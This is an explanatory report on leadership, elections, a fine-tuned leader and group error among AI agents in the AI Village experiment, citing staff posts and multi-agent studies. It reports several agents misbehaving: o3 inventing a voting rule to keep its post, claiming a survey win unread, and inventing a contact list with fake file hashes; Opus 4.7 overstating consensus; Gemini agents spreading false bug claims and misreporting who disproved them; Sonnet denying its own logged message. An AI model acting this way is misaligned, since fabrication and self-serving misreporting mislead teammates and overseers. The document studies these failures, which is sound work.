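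A Claude leader would have faced the same obstacles. A hall at $7,500 was too expensive, the library did not reply to the Claudes either, and no agent could telephone. A Claude would also have had to take over the lead. Sonnet and Opus could see for weeks that no venue had been found, and they responded by sending their own emails, but there is no sign that either proposed to replace o3. They did the leader's work without becoming leader, so o3 could keep giving instructions.

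### The showcase at The Fold

The evidence for the 2026 event is weaker. Nearly all of it comes from AI Digest's *Village Echoes* page, where Claude Sonnet 4.6 summarised the week from the agents' messages. There doesn't seem to be a staff recap or first-hand report to compare it with. The agents' profile pages list the same main roles, but Claude models also wrote those from the same record.

The 2025 event gives some idea of how far to trust such a summary. The machine-written timeline for that year agrees with staff and Schiavo on the order to drop the venues, the choice of park and the repair to the story. It is less accurate on details. For example, it puts o4-mini's arrival three days too early. The 2026 summary also quotes many chat messages, which are firmer evidence than the narration around them. Quotations support its accounts of the rehearsal, the cover for a silent teammate and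 one agent's explanation of its missed cue, but not the merging of the proposals or the figure of 15 guests.

On 8 June 2026, staff asked the four agents in #best to organise an event. GPT-5.5 proposed a "Human × AI Field Day" and Claude Opus 4.8 an "AI Village Showcase & Meetup", and the team merged the two almost at once. The event went ahead as the Showcase, though the cake had the Field Day name on it. Neither agent appears to have argued for its own version.

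Securing a venue took an afternoon. Schiavo, whom staff had brought in to assist, offered the agents two venues. They all chose The Fold, which holds about 150 people, and she signed the rental agreement. Her help spared the second team the job that had taken most of the 2025 team's time, so the second team never had to show that it could do that job itself.

GPT-5.5 took on the paperwork, making about twenty additions to the shared code repository on the first day, including a schedule, food plans and templates for volunteers. The machine-generated summary on AI Digest's *GPT-5.5* page calls it the event's "logistics spine" and also lists print files, draft emails and a to-do list for Schiavo among its work. Opus 4.8 checked details and noticed that the team had the wrong street for the venue before the error reached the flyers. Gemini 3.5 Flash and Kimi K2.6 hardly appear in the account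 of these first days.

Claude Fable 5 joined the Village on 9 June, with four days to go, and staff moved it into #best. It tested the event by going through every sign and handout as Sam, an imaginary shy guest with no technical background who would not ask for help. It found a station where a guest would get stuck with no fallback, outdated times on the schedule and a broken web page. The team fixed these faults the same day.

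Fable also built Prompt Relay, a phone game for guests, and the Artifact Wall, a projected page that displayed what guests wrote. It caught two printing errors just before the deadline. When Schiavo tested everything at The Fold on 12 June, Fable declared the digital side ready.

o4-mini had also joined an event team midway through. Both newcomers tried to influence the whole project on their first day, but Fable opened the files first and reported what was wrong with them. The others could check each fault for themselves. Fable ended up setting much of the team's work for that day without having to claim any authority over it.

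The clearest case of one agent directing the rest came on 11 June. The team had planned a demonstration in which the four original agents would speak in turn. Schiavo was running errands, so Opus 4.8 announced that it was "driving the Demo 2 rehearsal now while we're all awake". It put itself first, followed by GPT-5.5, Gemini and Kimi. They finished the sequence in under two and a half minutes, in the right order and without talking over one another. Opus had claimed a role, given instructions and finished the task. No agent had done all three for any important job in 2025.

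### Covering for absent agents

Just after midnight on 13 June, the day of the event, an admin told the team that Fable 5 could not take part. Anthropic had suspended access to the model because of an export control directive from the US government. The others had to look after what Fable had built.

The agents divided these tasks by announcing what each would do. Gemini 3.5 Flash took on clearing test entries from the Artifact Wall before the doors opened, and Opus agreed to be the first to respond to any bugs. GPT-5.5 told its teammates that it had written a backup script and would run it only if asked, so the script would not interfere with their work. Opus and Gemini still duplicated some work, each producing the same one-page guide for Schiavo's helpers.

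It also broke down when an agent stopped responding. Gemini hid the twelve test entries on time, but it had paused by the time Opus noticed two spam entries. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which was in the other room and had no part in the event, ended up removing them.

### Missed cues

The evening did not go as rehearsed. At 7:30 Schiavo gave Opus 4.8 its cue to welcome the guests, but Opus was consolidating its memory and did not respond for 69 seconds. GPT-5.5 prompted it in the chat. The agents then had to repeat their lines because they had left out the command that made the software read them aloud. Schiavo had to call Kimi's name twice before it delivered the fourth line.

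The demonstration began at 7:48 with a question about whom the agents were excited to see. GPT-5.5 answered before Opus could introduce the sequence, which broke the order they had practised. The agents still took turns until they reached Kimi, which said nothing. Schiavo called on Kimi twice more and suggested that the others improvise. Opus told the audience they would let Kimi's answer remain "a happy mystery" and closed the segment.

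Kimi explained afterwards that it had been consolidating during the demonstration, with an out-of-date memory. The two-and-a-half-minute rehearsal, with everyone ready, was too short to reveal the problem. The real event lasted three hours, and the agents spent much of it waiting.

The scaffold was also badly suited to waiting. Kozobarich describes an automatic reminder that staff had added because agents tended to idle or finish early. During the welcome, GPT-5.5 and Opus received it for pausing too often, when they should have been staying quiet and listening for a cue.

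Better leadership would have helped only a little here. GPT-5.5 could remind Opus that it was due to speak, but it could not interrupt the consolidation. After the event, the agents suggested more practical fixes. Kimi proposed never consolidating during a live slot and checking the chat every 15 seconds. The agents also suggested that whoever opens a segment should close it if a teammate stays silent for about 30 seconds. Opus had done roughly that for Kimi, once Schiavo prompted the team.

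### Who claimed, who directed and who finished

| Agent | Role it claimed or took up | Instructions it gave | Work it finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| **2025** | | | |
| GPT-4.1 | Writing the story | Few | The text |
| o4-mini | Coordinating | Asked for status reports | Little, in one day |
| o3 | Venue and phone calls | The most of any agent | Named the park |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | Slides, then publicity | Few | Slides, sign-up form, tweets, finding a host |
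| Claude Opus 4 | Filled gaps | Few | Four venue emails, story text, probably the live repair |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Art | Few | Images that nobody used |
| **2026** | | | |
| GPT-5.5 | Logistics | Prompted Opus on a missed cue | Schedule, plans, print files |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | Rehearsal, checking, bugs | Ran the rehearsal | Caught errors, covered for Kimi |
| Claude Fable 5 | Testing | Listed faults to fix | Prompt Relay, Artifact Wall |
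| Gemini 3.5 Flash | Clearing the Artifact Wall | None described | Hid the test entries |
| Kimi K2.6 | A speaking part | None described | Spoke in the welcome, missed the demonstration |

The 2026 half of the table is based on machine-written summaries, and a Claude model wrote the main one. That summary may describe Opus 4.8 and Fable 5 more favourably than a human observer would have. The request counts are a partial check because they record who asked whom for what, independently of the narrative. On the AI Digest page for Fable 5, Opus 4.8 has the highest net rate of requests (made minus received), at +0.5 an hour. GPT-5.5 is at +0.3 and Fable 5 at +0.2, while Gemini 3.5 Flash is at −0.3 and Kimi at −0.5.

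That order matches the event, but the figures include data from well into the autumn. From July, Opus 4.8 had the separate goal of helping every other agent achieve its goal, which would have given it many reasons to make requests. The chart on AI Digest's *Claude Opus 4.8* page covers a different set of agents and shows Opus at only +0.2 and GPT-5.5 at zero.

Opus 4.8's teammates carried out 96 per cent of its 422 requests, compared with 71 per cent of o3's 192. Opus may have made more sensible requests, and teammates can't carry out impossible ones, such as fetching a file that doesn't exist. Opus also had more capable teammates.

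Audience size is a poor measure of either team's leadership. The 2025 event drew 23 people to a park, and the 2026 event drew 15 to a hired hall after more than 70 had signed up. The first event was a novelty, and Schiavo knew many of those who came. A human found the second team a venue within hours, and its agents could spend the week on work they were good at. o3 never had that advantage, though it also made its own job harder for 26 days.

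## What happened when the agents chose a leader formally?

The 2025 event team never chose o3 as its leader. During a conversation about roles, o3 gave itself the title of ops (operations) lead, and over the following weeks it expanded the job into leading the whole Village. The agents later tried more formal methods. They voted on o3's position in June 2025, elected DeepSeek-V3.2 in January 2026, and trained a model to lead some of them in May 2026.

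### A vote on o3

Visitors in the chat seem to have suggested the first vote because o3 was issuing so many orders. Adam Binksmith describes it in The Cognitive Revolution's *The AI Village*, a podcast interview from that summer. The agents were asked whether to keep o3 as leader or switch to another. Claude Opus 4 voted to switch and Claude 3.7 Sonnet voted to keep o3. o3 apparently didn't vote, and Gemini 2.5 Pro missed the deadline after technical trouble. Although nobody had stated any rules, o3 then announced that under the stated rules a missing vote counted as a vote to keep, so it would remain leader.

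With one vote on each side, the invented rule decided the result. Binksmith was unsure whether o3 had made up the rule on purpose, since it often made up things that sounded businesslike. But o3 did something similar soon afterwards. When the agents surveyed people who had attended the park event about who should lead next, o3 declared itself the winner without reading the responses. Sonnet read them and found that the respondents wanted the leadership to rotate.

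According to the machine-written summary in AI Digest's *Holiday*, nine of the 13 responses favoured rotation. So the idea of rotating came from human guests, and o3 drew up the calendar. Sonnet would lead from 24 to 29 June, followed by Opus, Gemini and o3 for a week each.

Binksmith's account supports the survey result, but the calendar appears only in the machine summary, and the rotation probably barely started. On 25 June, the second day of Sonnet's term, each agent proposed three project ideas and the agents then voted. The next day, according to the timeline on AI Digest, staff opened a contest in which each agent ran its own shop and the most profitable shop won. The agents were now competing with each other, which would have left a leader little to do. Sonnet also rarely asked other agents to do anything, so if it led that week, it gave few orders.

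### Three candidates with nine approvals each

The second attempt was a goal that staff set for the village. On Monday 5 January 2026, Binksmith asked the agents to elect a leader, who would choose that week's goal. The details come from AI Digest's *Elect a village leader. They choose this week’s goal!*, which Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote from the agents' messages. There seems to be no staff account to check it against.

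Several Claude and Gemini models proposed voting procedures and platforms for candidates. GPT-5 produced a timetable and a ballot on Google Forms, but it never published the form. The agents kept waiting after the 10:35 deadline passed, then gave up on the form at 11:25 and voted in the chat. By then they had used more than a third of the day's four hours. Similarly, according to a machine-generated summary from AI Digest, DeepSeek wrote programs during a forecasting project that would start as soon as GPT-5 posted the address of a tracker, but GPT-5 never posted it.

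The agents used approval voting, in which each voter names every candidate it would accept and the candidate with the most approvals wins. DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro received nine approvals each.

The Village had about eleven agents that winter. If all eleven voted, each of the three front-runners, tied at nine approvals, was missing from only two ballots. At most six ballots therefore left out any of the three, and at least five approved all of them. In general, if n agents voted, at least 27 − 2n of them approved all three, which would be seven out of ten voters or all nine out of nine. A ballot that approves every front-runner has no effect on which of them wins. If one of those voters had approved only DeepSeek, DeepSeek would have won 9–8–8.

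In the run-off, DeepSeek received seven votes, one rival received one, and the other received none. At least nine agents must have voted in the first round, so at least one dropped out before the run-off.

The jump from a tie to 7–1 could mean that most agents preferred DeepSeek all along. Approval ballots would have hidden this, because they don't record which of two acceptable candidates a voter likes better. Or the first votes for DeepSeek may have swayed the other agents, since they voted in an open chat where each could read the earlier votes. The order and timing of the messages might help show which explanation is right, but the summary doesn't include them. Past performance doesn't explain the result. According to Tekofsky's review of 2025, Claude agents came out ahead on nearly every goal. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had raised most of the money in the first fundraiser, yet it got at most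 one vote in the run-off.

The next day, the system banner still listed the goal as electing a leader, so the agents were unsure whether to hold another election. GPT-5.1 ruled that DeepSeek's term lasted a week. The agents voted again anyway on the Friday of the same week, and DeepSeek won 9–0, with the support of Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had run against it.

### DeepSeek's week in office

DeepSeek's main power was choosing what everyone worked on. It picked an interactive fiction game on Monday and a knowledge base about the Village on Friday. Other agents did most of the work in between, as far as the summary shows.

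Claude 3.7 Sonnet put the game's files into an archive but left it private, so nobody else could open it. Once the other agents had access, they found syntax errors, duplicate scenes and broken links. The team made four repaired versions in three days. The first restored a missing scene but created new dead ends. The second removed the dead ends but broke the endings, and the third fixed the endings but included leftover development files.

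Claude Opus 4.5 took each version through the checks, and wrote six scenes from scratch because the backups contained only metadata. Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 wrote the validation scripts. Claude Sonnet 4.5 spent a day packaging an archive because its sessions ended early nine times. After every checker had approved the fourth version, DeepSeek declared the game "DEPLOYED AND SIGNED-OFF", about half an hour before the deadline.

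Opus 4.5 therefore looks more like the project's manager than DeepSeek does, partly because staff had asked for a leader to choose the goal and hadn't mentioned supervising the work. DeepSeek also did less damage than o3 did in 2025. Nothing in the summary suggests that DeepSeek invented rules or sent its teammates after things that didn't exist.

The agents merged and checked 40 entries for the knowledge base, and the finished archive ended up on the computer of their leader, DeepSeek. DeepSeek could only use typed commands, so it couldn't upload the file to Google Drive, and its teammates couldn't reach its computer over the network. It tried to post the archive in the chat as twelve blocks of text, but the chat cut off the first block for exceeding the length limit. At the end of the day, several agents were still waiting to reassemble the file.

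### Training a leader

On 26 May 2026, staff asked the four agents in #best to fine-tune their own leader. Fine-tuning trains a model on prompts paired with desired replies, so that its own replies become more like the examples. The agents used Tinker, a service that runs the training on its own computers. According to *Fine-Tuning Simplified*, Tinker trains an adapter, a pair of small matrices that modify the original model's weights when the model runs.

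AI Village's staff post gives the best account of what followed. GPT-5.5 first defined the leader's personality. The definition disappointed staff, who describe it as a manager that would serve the team as a delegation tool and have no vision of its own. Claude Opus 4.7 then suggested a very small model with about 8 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Small models train quickly, which suits early trials, but Opus gave little thought to whether one could operate the Village's tools, as the leader would have to.

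Opus wrote ten training scenarios while the other agents were still getting oriented. One scenario required the leader to avoid forcing a consensus. Meanwhile, Gemini 3.5 Flash proposed a 35-billion-parameter model because it would perform better. Opus ignored this proposal, assumed that GPT-5.5 agreed with its own plan, and told Kimi K2.6 that the team was close to consensus if Kimi was happy with the plan. Kimi agreed. But when Opus said this, it was the only one of the four agents in favour. Gemini had proposed something else, and GPT-5.5 and Kimi had given no opinion.

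The machine-written summary of the same days on AI Digest is more favourable. It describes Opus gathering the group around three sensible questions about the leader's skills, personality and training data. It omits Gemini's proposal, so someone who read only the summary would think the group chose the model together.

The agents had very little training data. They started with Opus's ten scenarios and added 25 rows from the Village's history, drawn from five days that Kimi had picked as examples of good leadership, for a total of 35. No later version exceeded 89 rows. Staff point out that even simple changes in behaviour usually take hundreds or thousands of examples. The agents could easily have written that many, since producing text is what language models do best.

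### Leaders that couldn't lead

The first trained leader went live on the opening day and sent no chat messages for eight minutes, according to AI Digest's *[Temporary] Fine-tuned Leader*, which is machine-written. It reasoned about what to click but never found the tool for sending messages, and an admin switched it off. Opus 4.7 blamed the training data, which consisted of messages about coordination, whereas a working agent's prompt also contains long instructions, tool descriptions and logs. The next day, the agents trained ten more versions and voted unanimously, but reluctantly, for the tenth in the series. GPT-5.5 insisted that the email to staff mention a known flaw in that version's output.

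On 28 May, this 8-billion-parameter leader gave one coherent reply and then began posting its tool commands as chat messages. It sent nearly the same complaint about this eight times in three minutes. Opus 4.7 blamed the training data, which consisted of messages about coordination and lacked the long instructions, tool descriptions and logs found in a working agent's prompt. In its view, the model had learned what a command looks like without learning how to issue one. Staff thought the model was too small. Both explanations could be true, because a more capable model would have needed less training to use the tools.

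Staff then told the agents to use the most capable model they could fine-tune, which was another Kimi K2.6. The agents prompted the Kimi already on their team to behave like the ideal leader, then trained the new copy on the 22 distinct rows this produced. Staff wondered whether training on the rows was any better than pasting them into the prompt. With training, each turn takes less compute and the model is less likely to be confused by other instructions. But so few examples could teach at most a style of giving orders, not a new ability. The agents specified that style as "concise, calm, evidence-seeking, and consensus-building but willing to make reversible decisions".

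One of the bigger improvements involved no training. Claude Opus 4.8, which joined the Village on 28 May, noticed that the team's test didn't include the current village goal, so the model used placeholders instead. Opus added one line stating the goal, and the model's score rose from 0.793 to 0.927.

In its first hour, the final version opened the Village website, which shows every agent's screen live, and got stuck in a loop watching its own screen. It told the team that the leader was stuck and recommended a restart. Gemini told it twice that it was describing itself. Staff doubt that the fine-tuning caused this, because the ordinary Kimi had shown mild signs of the same confusion on the first day of the goal. After closing the page, the new leader proposed a toolkit for coordinating agents and assigned the parts, and the team finished it that day.

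### Five days under the new leader

The leader took charge permanently on Monday 1 June, under a new goal, "Follow your leader!" At 17:04, according to messages AI Digest quoted, it announced Village Pulse, a dashboard of statistics about the Village, and gave each teammate a module to build. At 17:21 it reported that the program was fetching live data and producing reports. Kimi K2.6 had written the command-line interface, Opus 4.8 the analysis and GPT-5.5 the web page.

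For the rest of the week, the leader issued work in rounds, assigning each task to a named agent and defining when that task was finished. Friday alone had seven rounds of checks. Nearly every round included an order in capitals, "NO pausing. NO searching. NO standing by." By Friday evening the team had merged 60 sets of changes, and 392 automated tests covered every line and branch of the code.

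Staff found that the dashboard worked and looked roughly right, but the tests had missed one obvious mistake. Nobody had excluded humans from the statistics, so an admin called Adam appeared as a very competitive AI model.

The leader did some of the technical work itself, though probably less than its machine-written profile on AI Digest suggests. The profile credits the leader with catching a sorting bug that had put the reports in the wrong order. But in the message quoted as evidence, the leader thanks Kimi K2.6 for catching the bug and offers to write the fix.

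Its teammates praised it to the end. They had the power to vote it out at any time, and the leader's own notes from Friday record that nobody had called a vote. AI Digest's request counts also point to a very obedient team:

| Agent making the request | Teammates agreed | Teammates carried it out | Requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuned leader | 100% | 99% | 111 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 99% | 88% | 95 |
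| Kimi K2.6, without the title | 85% | 80% | 82 |
| o3 | 96% | 71% | 192 |

The third row is the most useful comparison, because the leader was a copy of Kimi with a little extra training, but the 19-point gap exaggerates the effect of being leader. The ordinary Kimi's figures, from its page on AI Digest, include the autumn, when it was recruiting teammates as subjects for experiments. Those requests ended with "no pressure", and most agents politely declined. The fine-tuned leader, by contrast, was assigning small programming jobs to agents whose only goal was to do them.

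Obedience didn't run in both directions. Teammates made 12 requests of the leader, and it carried out a third of them.

### Why did nobody vote it out?

AI Digest's staff think the agents didn't see leadership as very important. The agents had asked for a tool that would assign tasks smoothly, got one, and were then too inclined towards consensus to vote out a leader that mostly kept them moving. Staff compare them to a student who follows an assignment's instructions literally and misses its point.

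The voting record supports the claim about consensus. The agents voted unanimously for the 8-billion-parameter leader despite its known flaw, and for two versions of the Kimi leader. DeepSeek's opponent voted for DeepSeek. Village agents can also vote to remove a teammate. Kozobarich reports that they voted out GPT-5 and a second copy of Opus 4.5 during a role-playing game, but that game included secret saboteurs, so its rules gave the agents a reason to suspect each other.

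Staff say long-running memory may have changed what the agents wanted from a leader. Staff asked separate copies of three of the models, without the Village's history, to describe a good leader. Gemini 3.5 Flash recommended empowerment over micromanagement, GPT-5.5 also argued against micromanagement, and Opus 4.8 listed self-awareness. These descriptions don't much resemble the leader the team built. But the copies answered a general question, whereas the Village agents had to design something they could train within days, so a fair test would have given the copies the whole task.

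Memory is also a weak explanation for why the agents obeyed the permanent leader. Opus 4.8 had been in the Village for only two working days when that leader took over, so it had little history to influence it. It still carried out its assignments and called no vote, just like teammates with weeks of notes. However, according to the machine summary, it kept pausing despite an order in capitals not to, and the scaffold repeatedly sent it the automatic reminder for idle agents.

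That also counts against the idea that the ban on pausing explains everything. The ban didn't stop Opus from pausing, or Gemini 3.5 Flash from searching the chat history for new instructions when it finished a task. The agents also spent time without the leader, which staff suggest drove its followers too fast for them to reflect on how it was leading. A bug fix took the leader offline on Wednesday, and on Friday it ran out of credits for about an hour. According to the leader's notes, the team merged eight sets of changes in that hour, compared with the week's average of three an hour. So the team didn't need a stream of orders to keep working, and any member could have proposed a vote in that time with a single message.

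A simpler explanation is the wording of the goal. Staff had told the agents to follow their leader, and the scaffold repeats the goal in every prompt. When the January banner carried an instruction to elect a leader, the agents nearly held a second election the next morning and did hold one by the end of the week, although nobody is reported to have complained about DeepSeek. In June 2025, the vote on o3 seems to have been the visitors' idea. The agents tended to vote when someone asked them to, whatever they thought of the leader. On this view, the 99 per cent mostly measures obedience to staff.

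The agents may also have had no reason to remove their leader, since the jobs were clear and feasible and the dashboard worked. An unused vote would be more revealing under a leader that was obviously failing. One such leader posted its own commands in the chat, but staff removed it before the team had to decide. Experimenters who appoint a leader by prompt can vary the instruction and the leader's competence separately, while the Village ran one leader under one goal for one week.

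By November 2026, the Village had a formal lead again. Kimi K2.6 and Claude Opus 5 both wrote in their notes that Claude Fable 5.2 was leading the census of AI agents, but neither says how it got the position. Kimi's notes, dated 20 November on its AI Digest page, cite numbered rulings, up to Ruling 234, on a project that had started nine days earlier. One of Kimi's recent session titles is about waiting on standby for an assignment from Fable 5.2. In June, Kimi had been on a team that kept merging code when its leader went offline.

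## Why did whole teams follow a teammate who was wrong?

In June 2025, o3 invented a contact list, and its team lost four days because of it. Later teams went along with other false claims, some from agents that had never tried to lead.

### The 93-person contact list

The agents had just picked Dolores Park for their event, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet was starting to advertise it, when o3 brought up a mailing list of 93 people and told Sonnet to look it up. According to the staff recap on AI Digest, o3 also invented a "personal alumni slack", a private chat workspace.

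Sonnet took this as an instruction to create a file, and made an empty one called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story the event was meant to celebrate. The team's records now contained a file that seemed to support o3. An agent that opened it and found it empty could easily think the contacts had been lost.

The agents wrote the list into their memories and went looking for it. According to the machine-written timeline on AI Digest, o3 reported SHA-256 hashes (fingerprints computed from a file's contents) for files that weren't there. Several people in the chat told the agents repeatedly that the list had never existed, but they kept searching. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild the list from its own mailbox and got the addresses of its teammates and the Village's help desk. Sonnet did much the same and added three venues. o3 eventually contributed some San Francisco media outlets.

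In the timeline, the agents were searching for the mailing list by 3 June, a week before they chose the park. In the staff recap, they invented the list after that choice. The recap's order fits better with a 13 June message quoted in the timeline, in which an admin told the agents they were "categorically" wrong to think they had lost responses to their sign-up form. He thought one of them had hallucinated the loss and then all of them had recorded it. By then the mailing list seems to have become a set of missing sign-ups.

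Tekofsky reports that the list took more than eight hours of every agent's time. That was roughly a sixth of the team's about 50 running hours for organising the event. Staff kept o3 in the Village for another five months before retiring it at the end of November 2025.

### How an invention became a shared memory

o3 may not have meant to deceive anyone. Tekofsky, in *What Do We Tell the Humans?*, a staff post from November 2025, suggests that many of its inventions began as placeholders. Staff gave o3 an empty memory and asked it to open a Twitter account. When it got stuck, it proposed a made-up name and password. Staff suspected that after a few rounds of compression the name would still be in its memory but the fact that it was made up would not. They compared the agents and found that o3 invented data and then forgot it was fake far more than the others did. The test with an empty memory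 is useful because it shows that o3 didn't need months of Village history to start inventing things.

That may explain where the list came from, but the other three agents also had to accept it. Tekofsky blames "sycophantic agreement", and the agents did agree to nearly all of each other's requests. Teammates agreed to 97 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's 155 requests, according to AI Digest's *Gemini 2.5 Pro* page, almost the same rate as for o3's. AI Digest also reports that they agreed to all of Sonnet's requests and that Sonnet agreed to 99 per cent of those it received. These figures don't measure belief, but an agent that agrees to look for a file has usually accepted that the file exists.

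Memory consolidation, which tends to keep conclusions and drop the doubts about them, then preserved the error. This can't be the whole explanation, because the agents forgot or ignored plenty of true information. Gemini emailed one of its illustrations to all its teammates, and they ignored it. Staff said they were still working out why some information enters the agents' collective memory and some doesn't. One difference is that o3's list came with a task.

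Once several agents had the list in their notes, each could take the others' belief as confirmation. Suppose an agent thinks the list is as likely to exist as not, and that a teammate is three times as likely to mention it if it exists. A single mention should raise the probability that it exists to 75 per cent. If four teammates mention it independently, the probability should rise to almost 99 per cent (odds of 81 to 1). If three of them are only repeating the first, it should stay at 75 per cent. An agent can't tell these situations apart unless somebody has recorded where the claim came from.

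Experimenters have produced the same effect on purpose. Kozobarich describes *When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (2026), in which agents joined discussions where others offered persuasive but false evidence about verifiable facts, and later adopted the false claims as memories. She also describes another study in which two agents rightly rejected a suspicious request. Both had relied on the same sign of identity, which might have been compromised, but they counted their agreement as a second check.

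Some changes of mind would happen without group pressure. *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (2026) sorted 5,200 cases in which models answered exam questions and then saw other models' answers. It classed 37 per cent as reconsideration. Another 18 per cent were strict conformity, in which a model kept its answer when it reflected alone but switched after seeing its peers' answers without their reasoning. Reconsideration and strict conformity would look alike in the Village's chat.

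### Gemini's broken buttons

Gemini 2.5 Pro's false beliefs spread more slowly. It often missed the button it was trying to click and blamed the software. Kozobarich and Horwitz call it the Village's self-appointed "Bug Czar" in *The Drama and Dysfunction of Gemini 2.5 and 3 Pro*. It gave the bugs it reported elaborate names, such as the "chat-to-calculator bug", which it reported after trying to click a chat icon that wasn't there and opening the calculator instead. It once led its teammates through a week of debugging, and they documented 26 bugs.

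The Claude agents gradually came to believe in the bugs too. Kozobarich and Horwitz report that these agents stopped attempting tasks they were capable of because their teammates had persuaded them that the environment was broken. Tekofsky also reports that Gemini's claims made other agents doubt their own computers. Neither account includes a count of the tasks the agents gave up, and Kozobarich and Horwitz describe their post as far from rigorous.

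The Claudes had some reason to listen. Village software did sometimes fail, as when teammates could not open o3's shared files during the first fundraiser, so another fault was plausible. Believing that a task was impossible also took little effort, since an agent could then stop trying.

An admin eventually explained that most of the problems were user error. Gemini 3 Pro, a newer model from the same family, didn't take his word for it and sensibly asked for a human volunteer to try to reproduce the bugs. When nobody could, Gemini 3 Pro wrote in its memory that it had disproved the bugs itself, and didn't mention the admin.

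Teams did not follow every false report. In March 2026, while the agents were fixing faults in a role-playing game they had built, Gemini 2.5 Pro announced that creating a character was "impossible". No teammate could reproduce the problem, and 14 minutes later Gemini conceded that it affected only its own computer, according to a machine-written summary on AI Digest. o3 had once asked its teammates for this kind of check, and AI Digest quotes its preferred reminder as "can anyone else reproduce this, or is it just me?"

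By June 2026 Gemini 2.5 Pro believed that a hostile adversary was operating through its computer. On 22 June, staff asked the whole Village to help. AI Village's *Saving Gemini* says that teammates from several model families told Gemini it might be mistaken and urged it not to dismantle its firewall. Gemini's reasoning shows that it chose to work on the most hesitant agents, but they didn't give in either. The group persuaded Gemini in nine minutes. According to AI Digest's machine-written *Help Gemini 2.5 Pro!* (2026), the decisive evidence came from two simple tests, in which Gemini successfully fetched a web page and simulated installing a program.

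This looks like progress from 2025, and the newer models may well be harder to mislead. But staff had told the agents that Gemini was struggling and asked them to stay true to what they thought was "logical and real". The 2025 team got no such hint about o3. A week later, Gemini still had the correction in its memory but had gone back to blaming bugs.

### Eggs, whitespace and a denial

AI Digest's *Develop a turn-based RPG together while voting out Easter Egg saboteurs!* (2026) quotes the staff message that set out the rules of the March 2026 sabotage game. The agents were to build a role-playing game together. Each morning every agent privately rolled a die, and any agent that rolled a one became a saboteur for the day and had to hide egg references in the game while keeping its role secret. The others could call a meeting, discuss their suspicions for five minutes and vote somebody out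 until the next day. A team of 12 agents would average two saboteurs a day.

GPT-5 had technical trouble on the first day and said little, which made the others suspicious. On the second day, DeepSeek-V3.2 converted the irregular spacing in one of GPT-5's scripts into the letters EGGEEEGEEGGEEG and declared that it had found a hidden egg. Tekofsky's *Can Agents Fool Each Other?* reports that every other agent went along with this and the vote was unanimous. GPT-5 apologised, though it was never a saboteur during the game.

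The evidence was close to worthless, because a string of 14 letters, each randomly E or G, contains "EGG" about 90 per cent of the time. Any agent could have pointed out that almost any untidy file would make its author look guilty, but apparently none did.

A few words from Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the opposite effect, making the team doubt good evidence. Only Kozobarich gives a full account. Sonnet mentioned in a routine progress update that it had rolled a one. Claude Opus 4.5 called this out, but Sonnet denied revealing anything. When Claude Opus 4.6 then produced the timestamped log, Sonnet replied that the others were confusing its private memory with the public chat.

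The others could have settled the matter by reading the message, but some looked for it and couldn't find it. The confession may have dropped out of their prompts by then, though Kozobarich doesn't give that as the reason. Opus 4.5, which had been right from the start, apologised for "amplifying unverified information". By the end of the day the group no longer trusted its own records.

Sonnet was supposed to hide its role, so the rules allowed the denial, whether Sonnet was lying or confused. The rules may also have made its teammates unusually ready to doubt a log from another player. This episode is therefore weaker evidence about ordinary teamwork than the contact list, where nobody had an assigned reason to deceive.

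### When one agent holds the decisive fact

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) tested groups of Claude agents, one model at a time, and most of the groups made bad decisions together. This is a reason to doubt that these teams followed mistaken teammates mainly because models from different developers misread each other, though that may have contributed.

The experiment used a hidden profile, a kind of puzzle that psychologists devised in the 1980s to study human groups. Everyone shares some information that points to the wrong choice, while individual members hold other facts that show which choice is right. Suppose four people are choosing between two houses. All four know that the first is cheaper and larger, but only one knows that its foundations are failing. The group will choose well only if that person mentions the foundations and the others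 give the fact enough weight.

A meta-analysis summarised in *Consilience* (2026) found that groups of people spend much more time on what everybody already knows than on what only one member knows, and that they find the right answer less often than groups in which everyone has all the facts. The same comparison works for AI agents. *Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (2025) explains that testing a single agent with all the information shows whether the model can solve the problem at all, so any shortfall in the group comes from the interaction.

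Anthropic's groups of four chose between two options in scenarios such as hiring, investing and buying property. They discussed the choice and then voted. A group succeeded if most of its votes went to the better option. Each model went through 400 episodes.

| Who decided | Chose the better option |
|---|---|
| One agent with all the facts | Nearly 100% |
| Four copies of Claude Mythos 5 | About 85% |
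| Four copies of another Claude model | 17% to 36%, depending on the model |

With 400 episodes, chance can't explain a gap of nearly 50 points between Mythos 5 and the next best model. The lower scores should be compared with 31 per cent, which is how often the better option would get at least three votes if four agents voted by tossing coins. So most of these discussions did little or no good, even though each model could solve the problem almost every time when it had all the facts.

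The scores don't show what went wrong in each group. An agent may never have mentioned its fact, or may have mentioned it and then given way, or its teammates may have ignored it. *Multi-agent discussion gains less when dissent is withheld* (2026) uses a design that can distinguish these cases. In every round, each agent writes down a private answer, a public answer for the group, and which of its own documents it wants to share. An agent whose private answer differs from its public one has gone along with the group without being persuaded.

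The Village team gave too much weight to a teammate who was wrong, which is the opposite of how groups fail at a hidden profile, where they give too little weight to a lone teammate who is right. Anthropic ran another test that is closer to the contact list case. An agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scripted scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody warned the agent that a scout might be unreliable. The scouts' reports overlapped, so the agent could catch the liar by comparing them. At higher rates of lying, Mythos 5 still made about 85 per cent of its routing decisions correctly, while the Sonnet models fell to 62 per cent.

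The agents in the Village had a harder problem, because the scripted scouts never copied the liar. Once Sonnet had created its empty file and the others had recorded the list, comparing notes would only have made the list look more real.

Anthropic points out that making agents generally more sceptical would reduce one error and increase the other. A team that doubted surprising claims would have wasted less time on o3's list but would also have been slower to accept the fact about the foundations. The agents need to judge each claim by its source and by whether anyone has checked it.

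### A family, a tone of voice or the first to speak?

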